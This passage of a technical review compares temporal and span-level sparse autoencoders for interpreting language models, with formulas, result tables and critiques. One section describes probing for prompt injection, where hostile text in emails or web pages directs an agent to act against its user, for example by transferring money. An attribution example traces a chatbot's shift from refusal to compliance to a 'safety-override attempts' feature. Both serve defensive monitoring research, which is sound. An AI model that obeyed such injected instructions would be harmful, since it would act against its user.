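To compare the trained models internally, the researchers trained one T-SAE with 24,576 features on layer 16 of a model that had learned from all the problems, then froze it and applied it to the models from the other runs. The T-SAE's loss used the order of tokens, but the study tracked its features over reinforcement learning steps.

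Each feature scored high if it activated on many kinds of reasoning words and little elsewhere. The researchers then looked for features whose score rose clearly in one training run but not in the other two. They found 35 in the run on hard problems, 5 in the run on easy ones and 4 in the run on medium ones. More new features did not mean better performance. Training on hard problems often weakened existing reasoning features and strengthened superficial patterns, such as the letters that name points in geometry.

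In the run on all problems, 13 features rose from scores near zero. One fires on the phrase that introduces a boxed final answer, and another on "we can write" before an equation. The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning built new reasoning behaviours from scratch. But the scores would also rise if the original model could already use these phrases and training made it use them more often. Running both the original and the trained model on the same text would help distinguish these explanations.

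The study also used the T-SAE features as a training signal, to change the weight of individual tokens in each update and to rank attempts when all eight had received the same reward. The resulting model averaged 38.4%, compared with 36.7% for ordinary training on all the problems. However, another table gives 37.6% for ordinary training, and training on medium problems alone reached 38.1%, so the benefit may be very small. The paper reports no results for the same training signal with a standard SAE, so it is unclear whether the temporal loss contributed to the benefit.

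### Whether slow features are semantic

The T-SAE treats persistence as a sign of meaning. This is reasonable for the subject of a passage, but duration and meaning can vary independently:

| | Brief | Lasting |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | "not" in "the drug did not work" | The subject of an article |
| Form | A comma | Text in capitals, a quotation or Python code |

The contrastive loss uses only how long a feature lasts and whether it differs between texts, so it would put a lasting format, such as a page written in capitals whatever its subject, in the high-level group as readily as a lasting subject. Meaning can also depend on something brief, such as a single "not" that reverses a sentence.

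The T-SAE's own features include both kinds of exception. In the text joined from four passages, the most active features included "Formal language", "Numbers and years" and one for text within quotation marks. Among the steering features, again assuming that the indices follow the split, "vaccines", "psychological concepts" and "metastasis and related disease concepts" are low-level, while "words related to Colorado or colon" and "words related to removal" are high-level. A language model wrote these labels, and a label such as "vaccines" does not show whether the feature tracks a subject or a word. Still, the list does not suggest a clean division between meaning and form.

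The reinforcement learning study also has examples of brief but meaningful features. A phrase that begins a new step in a proof lasts only a few tokens, yet it indicates what the model is doing. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) reports that concept features in per-token SAEs often fire at scattered positions and do not vary smoothly. The concepts themselves may come and go, or the scatter may result from spurious localization, the fault that the T-SAE tries to correct. The firing pattern in a standard SAE is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

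Forcing features to be smooth can also hide real changes. *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Dokme and Vishwanath, 2026) applied contrastive losses and Matryoshka groups to video model activations. TopK selection had reduced the correlation between successive frames by 36%, and the method raised it above that of the original activations. A code that is steadier than its input may have removed noise or missed something the model represents, and smoothness alone doesn't show which.

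A direct test would vary subject and format separately, for example by using exam questions and informal letters about both medicine and law. If the high-level codes mainly represented meaning, the codes for a medical exam question would be more similar to those for a medical letter than to those for a legal exam question. The MMLU experiment cannot test this because its texts are all exam questions in nearly the same format.

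Another limitation is that features are split into only two levels, high and low, although the features of a sentence, a paragraph and a book can last for different lengths of time. Bhalla and colleagues propose adding more levels in future work but expect this to require more memory and computation. Fixed levels would still set a timescale in advance for whole groups of features, whereas Luo and colleagues found that persistence varies widely between features.

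## Persistent SAEs and a learned decay rate for each feature (July 2026)

The T-SAE assigns 20% of its features to the high-level group before training begins. Temporal Feature Analysis (TFA), the method that *Priors in Time* proposes, also fixes a division in advance, using attention over earlier tokens to predict part of each activation and a sparse code to represent the rest. Neither method gives individual features their own timescales. Luo and colleagues object that in both methods the experimenter decides which part of the code carries temporal information, and that this biases the features the SAE learns. Their alternative, the Persistent SAE, learns a decay rate for each feature from reconstruction, with no contrastive term.

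### A running average for each feature

The encoder is that of a BatchTopK SAE. At each token it produces a sparse code a_t, with about 20 active features. A standard SAE would decode this code directly. The Persistent SAE first uses it to update a second vector, the persistent state h_t, and decodes that instead:

$$h_{j,t}=\lambda_j\,h_{j,t-1}+(1-\lambda_j)\,a_{j,t},\qquad \hat{x}_t=W_{\text{dec}}\,h_t+b_{\text{dec}}$$

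The persistence coefficient λ_j lies between 0 and 1, and the state starts at zero in every sequence. If all coefficients are zero, the model is a standard SAE. The update has the same form as the trace in the older learning rules for vision, but that trace affected only learning. The decoder of a Persistent SAE uses the state at every token, both during and after training.

Suppose a feature activates once with strength 10 and then stays silent. Its state depends on λ as follows:

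| Tokens since the activation | State, λ = 0.5 | State, λ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.099 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 0.098 |
| 10 | 0.005 | 0.090 |
| 69 | 0 | 0.050 |
| 255 | 0 | 0.008 |

The half-life, the number of tokens in which the state falls by half, is log 0.5 / log λ. It is one token for λ = 0.5 and about 69 tokens for λ = 0.99. Because of the factor 1 − λ, the states in each column add up to 10 in the long run, so a slow feature spreads the same activation over more tokens. It also takes longer to build up. Under a steady activation of 10, the state approaches 10 for any λ, but it takes about 69 tokens to reach 5 when λ = 0.99.

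The sparsity budget applies to a_t and not to h_t, so lasting features use less of it. Suppose a "physics" feature with λ = 0.9 activates with strength 30 at every tenth token. Its state falls from 4.6 to 1.8 between activations, so the decoder adds the physics direction at all ten tokens, but the feature takes a place in the budget at only one. A standard SAE would need a place at every token. This addresses the early complaint that per-token dictionaries use part of their budget on the same language or subject at token after token.

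Training finds λ_j by gradient descent, like any other weight. The relevant derivative is

$$\frac{\partial h_{j,t}}{\partial\lambda_j}=h_{j,t-1}-a_{j,t}+\lambda_j\,\frac{\partial h_{j,t-1}}{\partial\lambda_j}$$

In the first two terms, a higher λ_j gives more weight to the old state and less to the new activation. Training raises λ_j if this lowers the reconstruction error over the sequence.

Luo and colleagues cap λ at 0.999, which allows a half-life of about 693 tokens. But each training sequence has only 256 tokens and starts from an empty state, so a feature with λ = 0.999 and a steady activation would reach only 23% of its final level by the end of the sequence. Training therefore gives little opportunity to learn the slowest timescales that the formula permits.

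### The timescales that training finds

Luo and colleagues trained Persistent SAEs with 16,384 features on the same layers of Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B where they had measured persistence, using about 500 million tokens for each. Most features decayed quickly. On Pythia, the median λ was about 0.13, so a typical feature keeps about 13% of its state at the next token. The 95th percentile was about 0.44, which is still a half-life of less than one token.

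For later tests, Luo and colleagues call the 1% of features with the highest coefficients slow (164 features) and the lower half fast (8,192 features). Five slow features they list for Gemma, including one for cosmology and one for ethnic conflict, have coefficients of 0.77 to 0.92, or half-lives of about 3 to 8 tokens. Without new activations, the states of even these slow features would fade within a sentence or two. The corresponding list for Pythia includes features for muscle cars and for unusual weather with coefficients below 0.4. The paper places these in the top 1% too, which can't be right if the 95th percentile is 0.44.

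The distribution depends little on how the coefficients are initialised. Five methods gave medians between 0.134 and 0.142. Lengthening the training sequences from 32 to 512 tokens raised the median from 0.122 to 0.151 and the 95th percentile from 0.39 to 0.50. These increases are small for a sixteenfold change in length, but the percentiles do not cover the slowest 1% of features, where sequence length should matter most.

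Larger language models had higher coefficients. The median rose from 0.125 for Pythia-160M to 0.338 for Pythia-12B. Across ten models from three families, the rank correlation between the median and model size was 0.93. Luo and colleagues suggest that larger models may devote more features to long contexts, but they have not tested this. Alternatively, a dictionary of fixed size with 20 active features may leave more of a larger model's activation unexplained, so carrying old features forward can remove more error.

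To check the coefficients against measured persistence, the researchers sorted the features into fifths by λ and measured how long the signal along each feature's direction stayed raised. In both models, the signal lasted longer in groups with higher coefficients, but the timescales did not match. The median signal in standard SAEs was still above zero after 512 tokens, whereas a state with λ = 0.13 retains 0.03% of its value after four tokens.

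This gap is reasonable because the SAE has less need to carry forward a signal that attention keeps in the activation, where the encoder can detect it afresh at each token. One of the fast Gemma features responds to the terms of software licences, which can run for pages, yet its λ is about 0.001. The coefficient therefore measures how much a feature's own past helps the decoder, not how long the concept lasts in the text.

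### Reconstruction and smoothness

The table gives the Persistent SAE's own results, with smoothness measured both on the state and on the token-wise activation:

| | Pythia-160M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| FVE | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| Smoothness of the state: slow features | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Smoothness of the state: fast features | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Smoothness of the activation: slow features | 0.21 | 0.26 |
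| Smoothness of the activation: fast features | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Autointerp score: all features | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Autointerp score: slow features | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Autointerp score: fast features | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The matched BatchTopK SAEs explain 94% and 73% of the variance, so using past activations does not improve reconstruction. This fits the earlier context-correction experiment, in which past codes removed less than 1% of the error. In another version of the paper, the Persistent SAE explains only 66% of the variance on Gemma.

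The comparison is not quite equal, because the state contains leftovers from earlier tokens. It has an average of 476 non-zero entries on Pythia and 560 on Gemma, compared with about 20 in a standard code. Luo and colleagues therefore kept only the largest entries of every code before decoding. With 20 entries, the Persistent SAE's FVE fell from 0.933 to 0.921 on Pythia and from 0.725 to 0.689 on Gemma. With 80, it returned to its full value. They conclude that the leftovers contribute little and that the method matches standard SAEs under the same limit. This is nearly true on Pythia, but on Gemma the BatchTopK SAE kept an FVE of 0.717 with 20 entries, almost three percentage points more than the Persistent SAE. Someone reading only the Persistent SAE's top 20 entries would miss part of what its decoder uses.

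The smoothness of slow features follows largely from the formula. Rearranging the update gives

$$h_{j,t}-h_{j,t-1}=(1-\lambda_j)\,(a_{j,t}-h_{j,t-1})$$

so a feature with λ = 0.9 moves only a tenth of the way towards its new activation at each token. Luo and colleagues acknowledge this and report the activations separately. Before averaging, the slow features score 0.21 and 0.26, which is rougher than the features of the other SAEs they trained, at 0.13 to 0.15. A low smoothness score therefore can't show that the encoder found steadier concepts.

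### Where features fire, and why slow ones are harder to explain

Fast features tend to respond to a particular string, such as "U.S. Pat. No." or the word "In" at the start of a sentence. Slow features respond to scattered words in a passage on one subject, such as an account of a cancer registry.

Luo and colleagues examined this pattern by part of speech. They divided the share of a group's activations that fall on a category by that category's share of the corpus. If nouns make up 20% of tokens but receive 30% of the activations, the ratio is 1.5. Punctuation and conjunctions often mark boundaries and links between parts of a text, so the researchers separated them from other function words. Unlike a noun, a full stop or "and" has very little meaning of its own, so a feature that fires there must rely mostly on information that attention has brought from earlier tokens. The researchers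 conclude that local lexical content activates fast features, while slow features follow the broader context.

This helps explain the lower autointerp scores of slow features. GPT-4o-mini wrote the explanations and tested them on the token-wise activation a_t, not on the state. Suppose a cosmology feature fires on three of the thirty tokens in a passage. Its average may follow the subject well, but the explanation "cosmology" doesn't indicate which three tokens activate it. For a feature that fires on a fixed phrase, an explanation such as "the phrase U.S. Pat. No." identifies the tokens directly.

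The exact position of an activation also matters less to reconstruction for slow features. With λ = 0.9, firing one token later changes the later states by about 10%, so training does less to make slow features fire at predictable positions. This resembles spurious localization, the unexplained switching that critics found in per-token dictionaries, but the running average smooths it over. An autointerp test on the states would show whether people could explain the smoothed signal better.

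### Tracking the subject of a text

If slow features accumulate context, a few of them should be enough to identify the current subject. Luo and colleagues tested this by joining equal-length segments of MMLU questions from five subjects, such as astronomy and business ethics, and training a linear classifier to predict the subject at each token. They held out whole source documents for the test.

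Luo and colleagues measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the classifier ranks a random token from a given subject above a random token from another. Guessing gives 0.5. On Gemma, the slowest 0.5% of the features, about 82 of them, reached 0.79, compared with 0.83 for the whole dictionary and 0.54 for a random 0.5%. They report that ranking features by λ, which needs no subject labels, performs nearly as well as a ranking that uses them.

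The subject signal comes mostly from the averaging. In a text made from four sentences on different subjects, the average cosine similarity between the slow features' states was 0.57 higher within a sentence than across sentences. For the same features' activations, the difference was 0.03. But a running average makes nearby tokens similar even if the input is random. With λ = 0.9, averaged noise has a correlation of 0.9 between adjacent tokens and 0.35 between tokens ten apart. The classifier is better evidence than similarity within one text, since it has to recognise the same subject in a new document.

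### Averaging a standard SAE afterwards

The simplest rival is an ordinary SAE with a running average added after training. Luo and colleagues took the trained BatchTopK SAE for Gemma, left its encoder unchanged and applied the same recurrence to its codes. In some versions all features shared a fixed λ. In others, each feature learned its own. The table gives FVE after refitting the decoder of each averaged SAE, and AUC for different shares of the dictionary:

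| Representation | Order of features | FVE | AUC, 1% | AUC, 10% | AUC, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK, no averaging | Random | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| Averaged, λ = 0.5 | Random | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| Averaged, λ = 0.9 | Random | 0.33 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Averaged, λ = 0.99 | Random | 0.12 | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| Averaged, learned λ | Slowest first | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
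| Persistent SAE | Random | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| Persistent SAE | Slowest first | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.83 |

Whether the Persistent SAE outperforms all these baselines, as Luo and colleagues conclude, depends on the use. With the whole dictionary available, the standard SAE averaged with λ = 0.9 identifies subjects best, scoring 0.91 compared with 0.83 for the Persistent SAE. Its poor reconstruction need not matter, because a researcher could decode from the original code and use the average only to follow the subject. For someone who wants a subject classifier and can supply labels, averaging an existing SAE is more accurate and takes less compute.

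The Persistent SAE does better when only a few features are available. Its slowest 1% of features reach 0.80, compared with 0.56 for the averaged SAE with learned coefficients. Both reconstruct equally well, so this supports the claim that training the encoder together with the timescales concentrates subject information in a few features. However, the averaged SAE learned its coefficients from much less data. It made three passes over 890,000 tokens, with a typical feature activating about 1,100 times per pass, while the Persistent SAE learned its coefficients over the full 500 million tokens.

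The versions with a fixed λ also had no timescale for ranking their features, so the classifier received randomly chosen ones. Ranking the standard SAE's features by measured persistence and then averaging them would give a stronger baseline that still needs no labels.

### Sharing coefficients between features

Another ablation on Pythia reduced the number of separate coefficients. With one coefficient for the whole dictionary, λ settled at about 0.04, which makes the model almost a standard SAE. With ten or more, the median stayed near 0.13, and adding more mainly extended the upper end of the range. The 95th percentile was 0.18 with 100 coefficients and 0.44 with one for every feature. The relation between learned coefficients and measured persistence also became clearer as the number of coefficients increased.

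The low global value shows that most features work best with little memory, and that a single timescale would work poorly for the few that benefit from more. It does not show that thousands of different timescales are necessary. Luo and colleagues grouped features by their position in the dictionary, which is arbitrary at the start of training, so a group of 164 could contain features suited to very different rates. Four or five coefficients shared by features with similar persistence might work nearly as well, but the experiment did not test this.

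### Monitoring for prompt injection

Luo and colleagues also applied the slow features to prompt injection, an attack in which hostile text in an email or web page instructs an AI agent to do something its user did not ask for, such as transferring money. The agent may act on the instruction many steps after reading it, so the researchers wanted a signal that lasts beyond the hostile text.

The experiment used records of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct working on banking, travel and office tasks in AgentDojo, a collection of simulated tasks for testing prompt injection attacks. The positive examples contained an injection, but the agent did not carry out the attacker's goal, so a classifier could not rely on an obviously harmful action at the end. The negative examples contained no injection.

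The researchers then ran Gemma-2-2B on the text of each record and collected its layer-12 activations. They trained linear probes (logistic regressions on SAE features) at the last token of the untrusted text, then applied them without retraining at points up to 350 tokens later. At the first point, probes on the token-wise features of the Persistent SAE and the standard SAEs were 94.0–96.7% accurate. At later points, their accuracy fell towards chance, while the slow features stayed informative.

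The slow states can't have carried the signal that far by themselves. The highest coefficient among the slow Gemma features listed in the paper is 0.92, which leaves about one part in ten trillion after 350 tokens. Even λ = 0.99 would leave only 3%. New activations must have renewed the signal, either because Gemma's activations still contained information about the injection or because the later text differed. For example, an agent that has ignored a hostile instruction might comment on it. Running the same later text after an injection and after a harmless passage would distinguish the two explanations.

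In a second experiment, the researchers cut each record at various distances after the untrusted text and added a question asking whether it should be flagged, with "yes" or "no" as the answer. They built a steering direction v from the 128 features with the largest probe weights, by adding up the features' decoder directions in proportion to those weights. At the last token of the question, they added this direction to Gemma's activation, or subtracted it, at 10% of the activation's length. The effect is

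$$\Delta=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[s(x+\alpha v)-s(x-\alpha v)\big]$$

where s is the model's preference for "yes" over "no" and α scales the direction. If s is 0.4 after adding the direction and −0.2 after subtracting it, Δ is 0.3. The slow features had the largest effect, and it was positive at every distance. The effects of fast features and standard SAEs were near zero or negative.

This shows that the direction can push Gemma towards "yes". It is weaker evidence of memory over long distances, because the researchers inserted the same direction at the question each time. The effect could persist at 350 tokens even if the model retained nothing from the injection. A larger effect also doesn't mean better judgement. Gemma's own answers had an AUC of 0.51, no better than guessing, and adding the direction to every record would encourage "yes" for harmless ones too.

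The study also provides no evidence about what happened inside the agent, because a separate, much smaller model processed a transcript of the agent's work. The interventions changed only that model's answer, and Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown any effect on the agent's actions. A simpler design for practical monitoring is to run an accurate probe when the untrusted text arrives and have an ordinary program store the alarm. Slow features would have an advantage over this design if the danger became clear only gradually, from several passages that each looked harmless.

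### What a fixed decay rate cannot express

Each coefficient is fixed after training, whatever the text. Suppose a quotation feature has λ = 0.9 and a state of 3 when the quotation closes. Ten tokens later the state is still 1.05. The feature's activations can't be negative, so the encoder can't clear the state. It can only activate another feature that points in the opposite direction, which uses a place in the budget. With λ = 0.5 the state would disappear quickly, but it would also halve at every token inside the quotation where the feature did not fire. This compromise may be one reason the learned coefficients are so low. A coefficient that depended on the input could stay near 1 within the quotation and drop to 0 at the closing mark.

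The recurrence also keeps features separate. A feature for "Dr." can prolong its own state but can't raise the state of a surname feature. Letting any feature affect any other would require a matrix of about 268 million weights instead of 16,384 coefficients. The earlier test of links between features on a standard SAE gave little reason to add them, at least for reconstruction.

The encoder doesn't use past activations either. As in a standard SAE, it computes a_t from x_t alone, without h_{t−1}. The state can make up for a missed activation by keeping some of the feature's earlier strength, but it keeps just as much when the feature should have switched off. Luo and colleagues leave resets, links between features and other richer dynamics to future work.

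## One code for a window, a chunk or a whole turn (June to September 2026)

A Persistent SAE carries information from one token to the next, but like the T-SAE it produces a code at every token, so its output grows with the text. With 128 active features per token, a researcher would have 25,600 feature strengths to read for a 200-token reply. Several methods from 2026 instead assign one code to a span of text. Turn-averaged SAEs and chunk-level SAEs encode the span's average activation, while temporal crosscoders encode a few neighbouring activations together without averaging them.

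### Encoding the average of a turn

In June 2026, researchers at Anthropic and its fellows programme described the simplest version in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*. A turn is one message in a conversation, from either the user or the assistant. For a turn of n tokens, they compute the mean activation and train a BatchTopK SAE to reconstruct it:

$$\bar x=\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{n}x_t,\qquad \mathcal{L}=\lVert\bar x-\text{dec}(\text{enc}(\bar x))\rVert_2^2$$

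The mean has as many entries as a single activation, so the architecture and training code can stay the same. The researchers used activations from Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, an open chat model, on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of conversations with chatbots. The SAE had 32,768 features and a budget of 128 active features per turn. The assistant's turns contained 266 million tokens but gave only about 1.58 million means, so turns averaged about 170 tokens.

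Averaging weakens any feature that is active for only part of the turn. Suppose each activation is a sum of feature directions d_j with strengths s_{j,t}. The mean is then

$$\bar x=\sum_j\Big(\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{n}s_{j,t}\Big)d_j$$

so each feature contributes its average strength. In a turn of 200 tokens, this gives:

| Feature | Strength when active | Active tokens | Strength in the mean | Share kept |
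|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unusual word | 10 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.5% |
| Concept at scattered positions | 10 | 40 | 2 | 20% |
| Concept in one long sentence | 10 | 40 | 2 | 20% |
| Style of the whole turn | 3 | 200 | 3 | 100% |

The style is weaker than the unusual word at any one token, but 60 times stronger in the mean. With a limited budget, the SAE will usually represent the style and drop the word. The researchers compare the average to a low-pass filter, which removes rapid changes from a signal and keeps slow ones. The comparison is only partly right, because the mean depends on how often a feature is active and not on how slowly it changes. The scattered concept and the concept confined to one sentence therefore contribute equally to the mean.

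Averaging can dilute text that is brief but important. A hostile instruction of 20 tokens in a message of 2,000 would keep 1% of its strength. It would keep more if attention carries the information forward, since the language model may then represent "this message contains an attack" at hundreds of later tokens. It may also keep less, because models sometimes concentrate information in one place. The researchers cite earlier findings that the activation at a full stop summarises the preceding sentence, and that the last token of a name holds much of the model's information about the person or thing. A plain average gives these tokens no extra weight.

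### Concepts that fire at scattered positions

The researchers used averaging instead of a smoothness loss because they had noticed that features for concepts in standard SAEs often fire at scattered positions. If a concept really comes and goes, the loss that Bhalla and colleagues apply to adjacent tokens penalizes a feature that tracks it accurately, while averaging over the turn doesn't penalize the gaps.

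The researchers report no measurement of how common scattered firing is. The slow features of Persistent SAEs offer some independent support, since they too respond to scattered words within a passage on one subject. But the scatter could be spurious localization, where the SAE's threshold sets a weaker signal between the activations to zero. Suppose the activation's component along a feature's direction is 2 at 40 tokens of a 200-token turn and 0.6 at the other 160, and the feature fires only above 1. A per-token SAE shows 40 isolated activations, which average 0.4 over the turn. The component itself averages 0.88, because that average includes the signal at the 160 tokens where it was too weak to activate the feature.

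In this example, averaging helps because it happens before the threshold is applied. Summing a per-token SAE's codes can't recover the signal that the threshold has already removed. Luo and colleagues found that the component along a feature's direction often stays raised long after the feature fires, which fits this explanation. But their measure includes tokens where the feature fires again, so it doesn't show how much signal remains between firings. Measuring the component only at tokens where the feature is off would distinguish weak, continuous concepts from intermittent ones.

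### Keeping the detail of single tokens

A turn-averaged SAE cannot reconstruct individual tokens, so the researchers also tried two combined designs. The decoupled SAE trains one dictionary on the mean and another on each token's deviation from it, x_t − x̄, with 64 active features each. The nested SAE has a single dictionary whose first h features must reconstruct the mean, while all of them together reconstruct each token:

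$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_t\lVert\text{dec}(\text{enc}(x_t))-x_t\rVert_2^2+\alpha\,\lVert\text{dec}_h(\text{enc}_h(\bar x))-\bar x\rVert_2^2$$

enc_h and dec_h use only the first h features, which were half of the dictionary in the main version. The T-SAE has the same Matryoshka arrangement, but it uses a contrastive comparison of neighbours instead of reconstructing the turn's mean.

| SAE | Error on turn averages | Error on single tokens |
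|---|---|---|
| Turn-averaged | 0.097 | 1.799 |
| Per-token | 0.355 | 0.162 |
| Nested | 0.116 | 0.167 |
| Decoupled | 0.128 | 0.212 |

The errors are squared errors divided by the average squared length of the target. A reconstruction of all zeros would score 1, so the turn-averaged SAE does worse on single tokens than outputting zeros. Dividing by squared length also makes turn averages look easy to reconstruct. If 80% of the squared length of a typical turn average came from a component that all turns share, an SAE that always returned this component would score 0.2. Its FVE would be zero, because FVE measures improvement over guessing the mean.

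The decoupled design also has a logical flaw for studying causes, because changing a turn-level feature leaves the token-level features unchanged. The change shifts every activation in the turn by the same vector, so the mean x̄ shifts by that vector too and x_t − x̄ stays the same.

### Describing a turn or telling it apart

In one of the researchers' examples, a chatbot wrongly answers a puzzle by saying that 95 is the highest number below 100 without the digit 9. One of the turn-averaged SAE's active features was for "Incorrect answers to digit-exclusion number puzzles". The per-token SAE had features for digits and numerical reasoning, but none for the mistake. The researchers picked such examples by hand to show the contrast between the two SAEs.

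For a broader test, they took 2,000 unseen turns and converted each SAE's active features on each turn into a list of 128 written descriptions. For the per-token and nested SAEs, they took either the sum or the maximum of each feature's strength across the turn's tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged the lists. In one test, it picked the turn that a list described from ten candidates. In two other tests, it saw a structured summary of the turn and chose the list that covered it better. A fourth measure, which didn't use a judge, was based on the similarity between numerical representations of the descriptions and the summary.

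| Features | Correct turn out of ten | Pairwise wins for coverage | Average rank among five | Similarity to summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn-averaged | 73.9% | 87.9% | 2.03 | 0.663 |
| Per-token, sum | 87.0% | 60.2% | 2.36 | 0.647 |
| Per-token, maximum | 95.0% | 67.0% | 2.47 | 0.617 |
| Nested, sum | 70.6% | 31.5% | 3.36 | 0.658 |
| Nested, maximum | 57.3% | 3.4% | 4.79 | 0.640 |

Per-token features identify a particular turn best because they preserve its rare words, while turn-averaged features give the better general description. The dilution calculation predicts this pattern, because one unusual word may be enough to recognise a text but adds almost nothing to the mean.

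The size of the advantage in coverage is less certain. The summary has 24 fields, such as tone, persona and audience level, and Claude was instructed not to quote or paraphrase the text, so broad descriptions score better. Claude also explained turn-averaged features from whole turns, but explained per-token features from texts with the activating tokens marked, which encourages it to describe tokens. Explaining the per-token features from whole turns would show how much of the gap comes from the wording of the explanations.

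The judge's verdicts also depended on how it was prompted. When the researchers wrote the start of Sonnet's answer, a common way to enforce an output format, turn-averaged features won 49.1% of comparisons, no better than chance. Without the prewritten start, they won 83.1% in the same check. With Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, as the judge, they won 82.7% with the prewritten start and 62.7% without it. The researchers discard the Sonnet setup with the prewritten start as unreliable, but the remaining figures still differ by up to 20 percentage points. On the measure that doesn't use a judge, turn-averaged features lead the summed nested features by only 0.005.

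The method also worked to some extent on texts much longer than its training examples. The researchers encoded each of two documents, about 27,000 and 30,000 tokens long, as a single average. For a paper on rendering grass in computer graphics, the turn-averaged SAE activated features for computer graphics and summaries of AI research that were missing from the per-token list. It also activated a feature for "Video game mechanics, tips, and lore explanations", which is related to the subject but wrong about the kind of text. The researchers chose these two documents from about 50.

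### Tracing causes through a long conversation

Researchers use attribution graphs to estimate how features affect one another and the model's output. Each node is an active feature, and each edge is an estimated effect. If each node represents a feature at a single token, a 250-token conversation with 128 active features per token at each of four layers has up to 128,000 nodes. If the conversation has ten turns and each node represents a feature over a whole turn, with 128 active features per turn at each layer, the maximum falls to 5,120.

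The weight of an edge from feature A in one turn to feature B in another is

$$W_{A\to B}=\frac{1}{|T_A|}\sum_{t\in T_A}\alpha_{A,t}\,\big(\hat d_A\cdot g_t\big)$$

where T_A is the source turn, α_{A,t} is A's strength at token t and d̂_A is A's direction. The gradient g_t measures how B's average input over its own turn would respond to a small change in the activation at token t. For turn-averaged features, α is the same at every token. Dividing by the length of the source turn prevents long turns from dominating the graph. It also means that the weight measures influence per token, so a long turn can have a larger total effect than its edges suggest.

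Over 14 turns in the main example, a chatbot refused a user's requests, then complied, and finally produced repetitive nonsense. The full graph had 7,239 nodes and 10.4 million edges. Automatic pruning left about 1,300 nodes, from which the researchers assembled a small subgraph by hand. In this subgraph, the nonsense traced back to a feature for attempts to override safety rules, and from there to features for nuclear weapons and safety disclaimers in earlier turns. The corresponding graph of per-token features led to "chemical compound names" and "JSON", which don't explain the nonsense. The example covers only one conversation, and a person chose which edges to follow.

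The smaller graph does not require training with averages. The researchers also grouped per-token and nested features into one node per turn, so all the graphs had similar sizes. They then changed source features in 300 conversations and measured how the target features responded. The predicted effects matched the measured ones less closely for turn-averaged features than for per-token or nested features. The nested SAE's features accounted for the largest share of the model's computation.

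Another experiment tested whether the graphs could identify which paragraph of a 12-paragraph system prompt was relevant to a question. When the question asked for 347 × 28, the mathematics paragraph's share of attribution rose from 6.2% to 7.0%. The relevant paragraph's share rose for all eight questions, but always by less than two percentage points and by nearly the same amount with every kind of SAE. The case for turn-averaged features is therefore that they are easier to read, not that they make tracing more accurate.

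### Predicting the passage next door

Averaging removes rare words but keeps frequent ones. A comma feature that fires with strength 10 on 20 of 200 tokens has a mean strength of 1, which can still be enough to include it in the code. In September 2026, *Beyond Token Scale* addressed this problem with chunk-level SAEs, which treat how much text to encode and what the code should predict as separate choices.

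The argument is that a standard SAE's training objective rewards reproducing anything that contributes to an activation, including spelling and formatting, which leaves less capacity for representing meaning. As a result, a feature that seems to represent backtracking (revising a failed plan) may actually respond to the word "wait". It would then fire on a request to wait by an entrance but not on a passage in which someone finds the road blocked and turns back.

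A chunk is a continuous span of 32, 64, 128, 256 or 512 tokens. The researchers took pairs of adjacent, non-overlapping chunks A and B from the same document, using all 25 combinations of lengths. They ran the language model on each chunk separately, restarting the position count, so attention could not carry information from one chunk into the other. With mean activations μ_A and μ_B, and f for the SAE's encoder and decoder together, the two basic losses are

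$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mean}}=\lVert f(\mu_A)-\mu_A\rVert_2^2$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cross}}=\tfrac12\Big(\lVert f(\mu_A)-\mu_B\rVert_2^2+\lVert f(\mu_B)-\mu_A\rVert_2^2\Big)$$

Both also have a small term that revives inactive features. The Mean-Chunk SAE reconstructs its own input, like a turn-averaged SAE, while the Cross-Chunk SAE predicts the neighbouring chunk. A third version, Joint-Chunk, reconstructs the input from its whole code and predicts the neighbour from the first half.

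Suppose that chunk averages vary in two perpendicular directions. One represents the subject, which has a variance of 4 and is the same in both chunks. The other represents wording, which has a variance of 9 and is unrelated between chunks. If the code can keep only one direction, Mean-Chunk keeps the wording, because this leaves an error of 4 instead of 9. Cross-Chunk, which predicts B from A, keeps the subject, because this leaves an error of 9. Keeping the wording would leave the full error of 13, because A's wording doesn't help predict B.

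This is close to the principle behind slow feature analysis, applied to passages instead of moments. It doesn't need mismatched pairs to prevent a constant code, because a constant code would leave all 13 units of error. But like the T-SAE's loss, it rewards encoding a lasting format as much as a lasting subject.

The researchers trained all versions on layer 21 of Qwen3.5-9B-Base, with 65,536 features and a budget of 128, and compared them with a BatchTopK SAE and a T-SAE. Their T-SAE divides the similarities in the contrastive loss by a temperature of 0.1, which the original formula lacks. Every SAE used the same billion tokens from the Pile. The token-level SAEs therefore had a billion training examples, but the chunk-level ones had only about five million because their chunks averaged about 198 tokens.

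On a validation sample, a dense neural network could predict 67.7% of the variance of one chunk's average from the neighbouring chunk's average. Joint-Chunk's sparse code predicted 67.0%, so sparsity barely reduced how well the neighbour could be predicted. The code also explained 92.6% of the variance of its own input. Some of the variance that neighbouring chunks share may come from the type of document, such as source code or an academic paper.

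### Results for chunk-level SAEs

A language model estimated how many features represent concepts by examining ten strongly activating passages for each of 1,000 randomly chosen features. It counted a feature as high-level if one idea explained at least six of the passages and no simple rule about words or format was enough to explain them. The share of high-level features was 34.8% for Mean-Chunk, 17.2% for BatchTopK and 16.8% for the T-SAE.

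The judge saw 128-token passages without marks showing where a feature fired, which suits features that describe whole passages. To recognize a token-level feature for negation, the judge would have to notice that ten unrelated passages all contain a "not". The T-SAE also reserves 80% of its features for local detail, so a random sample consists mostly of features that are not trained to be high-level. Testing its first 20% separately would be more informative.

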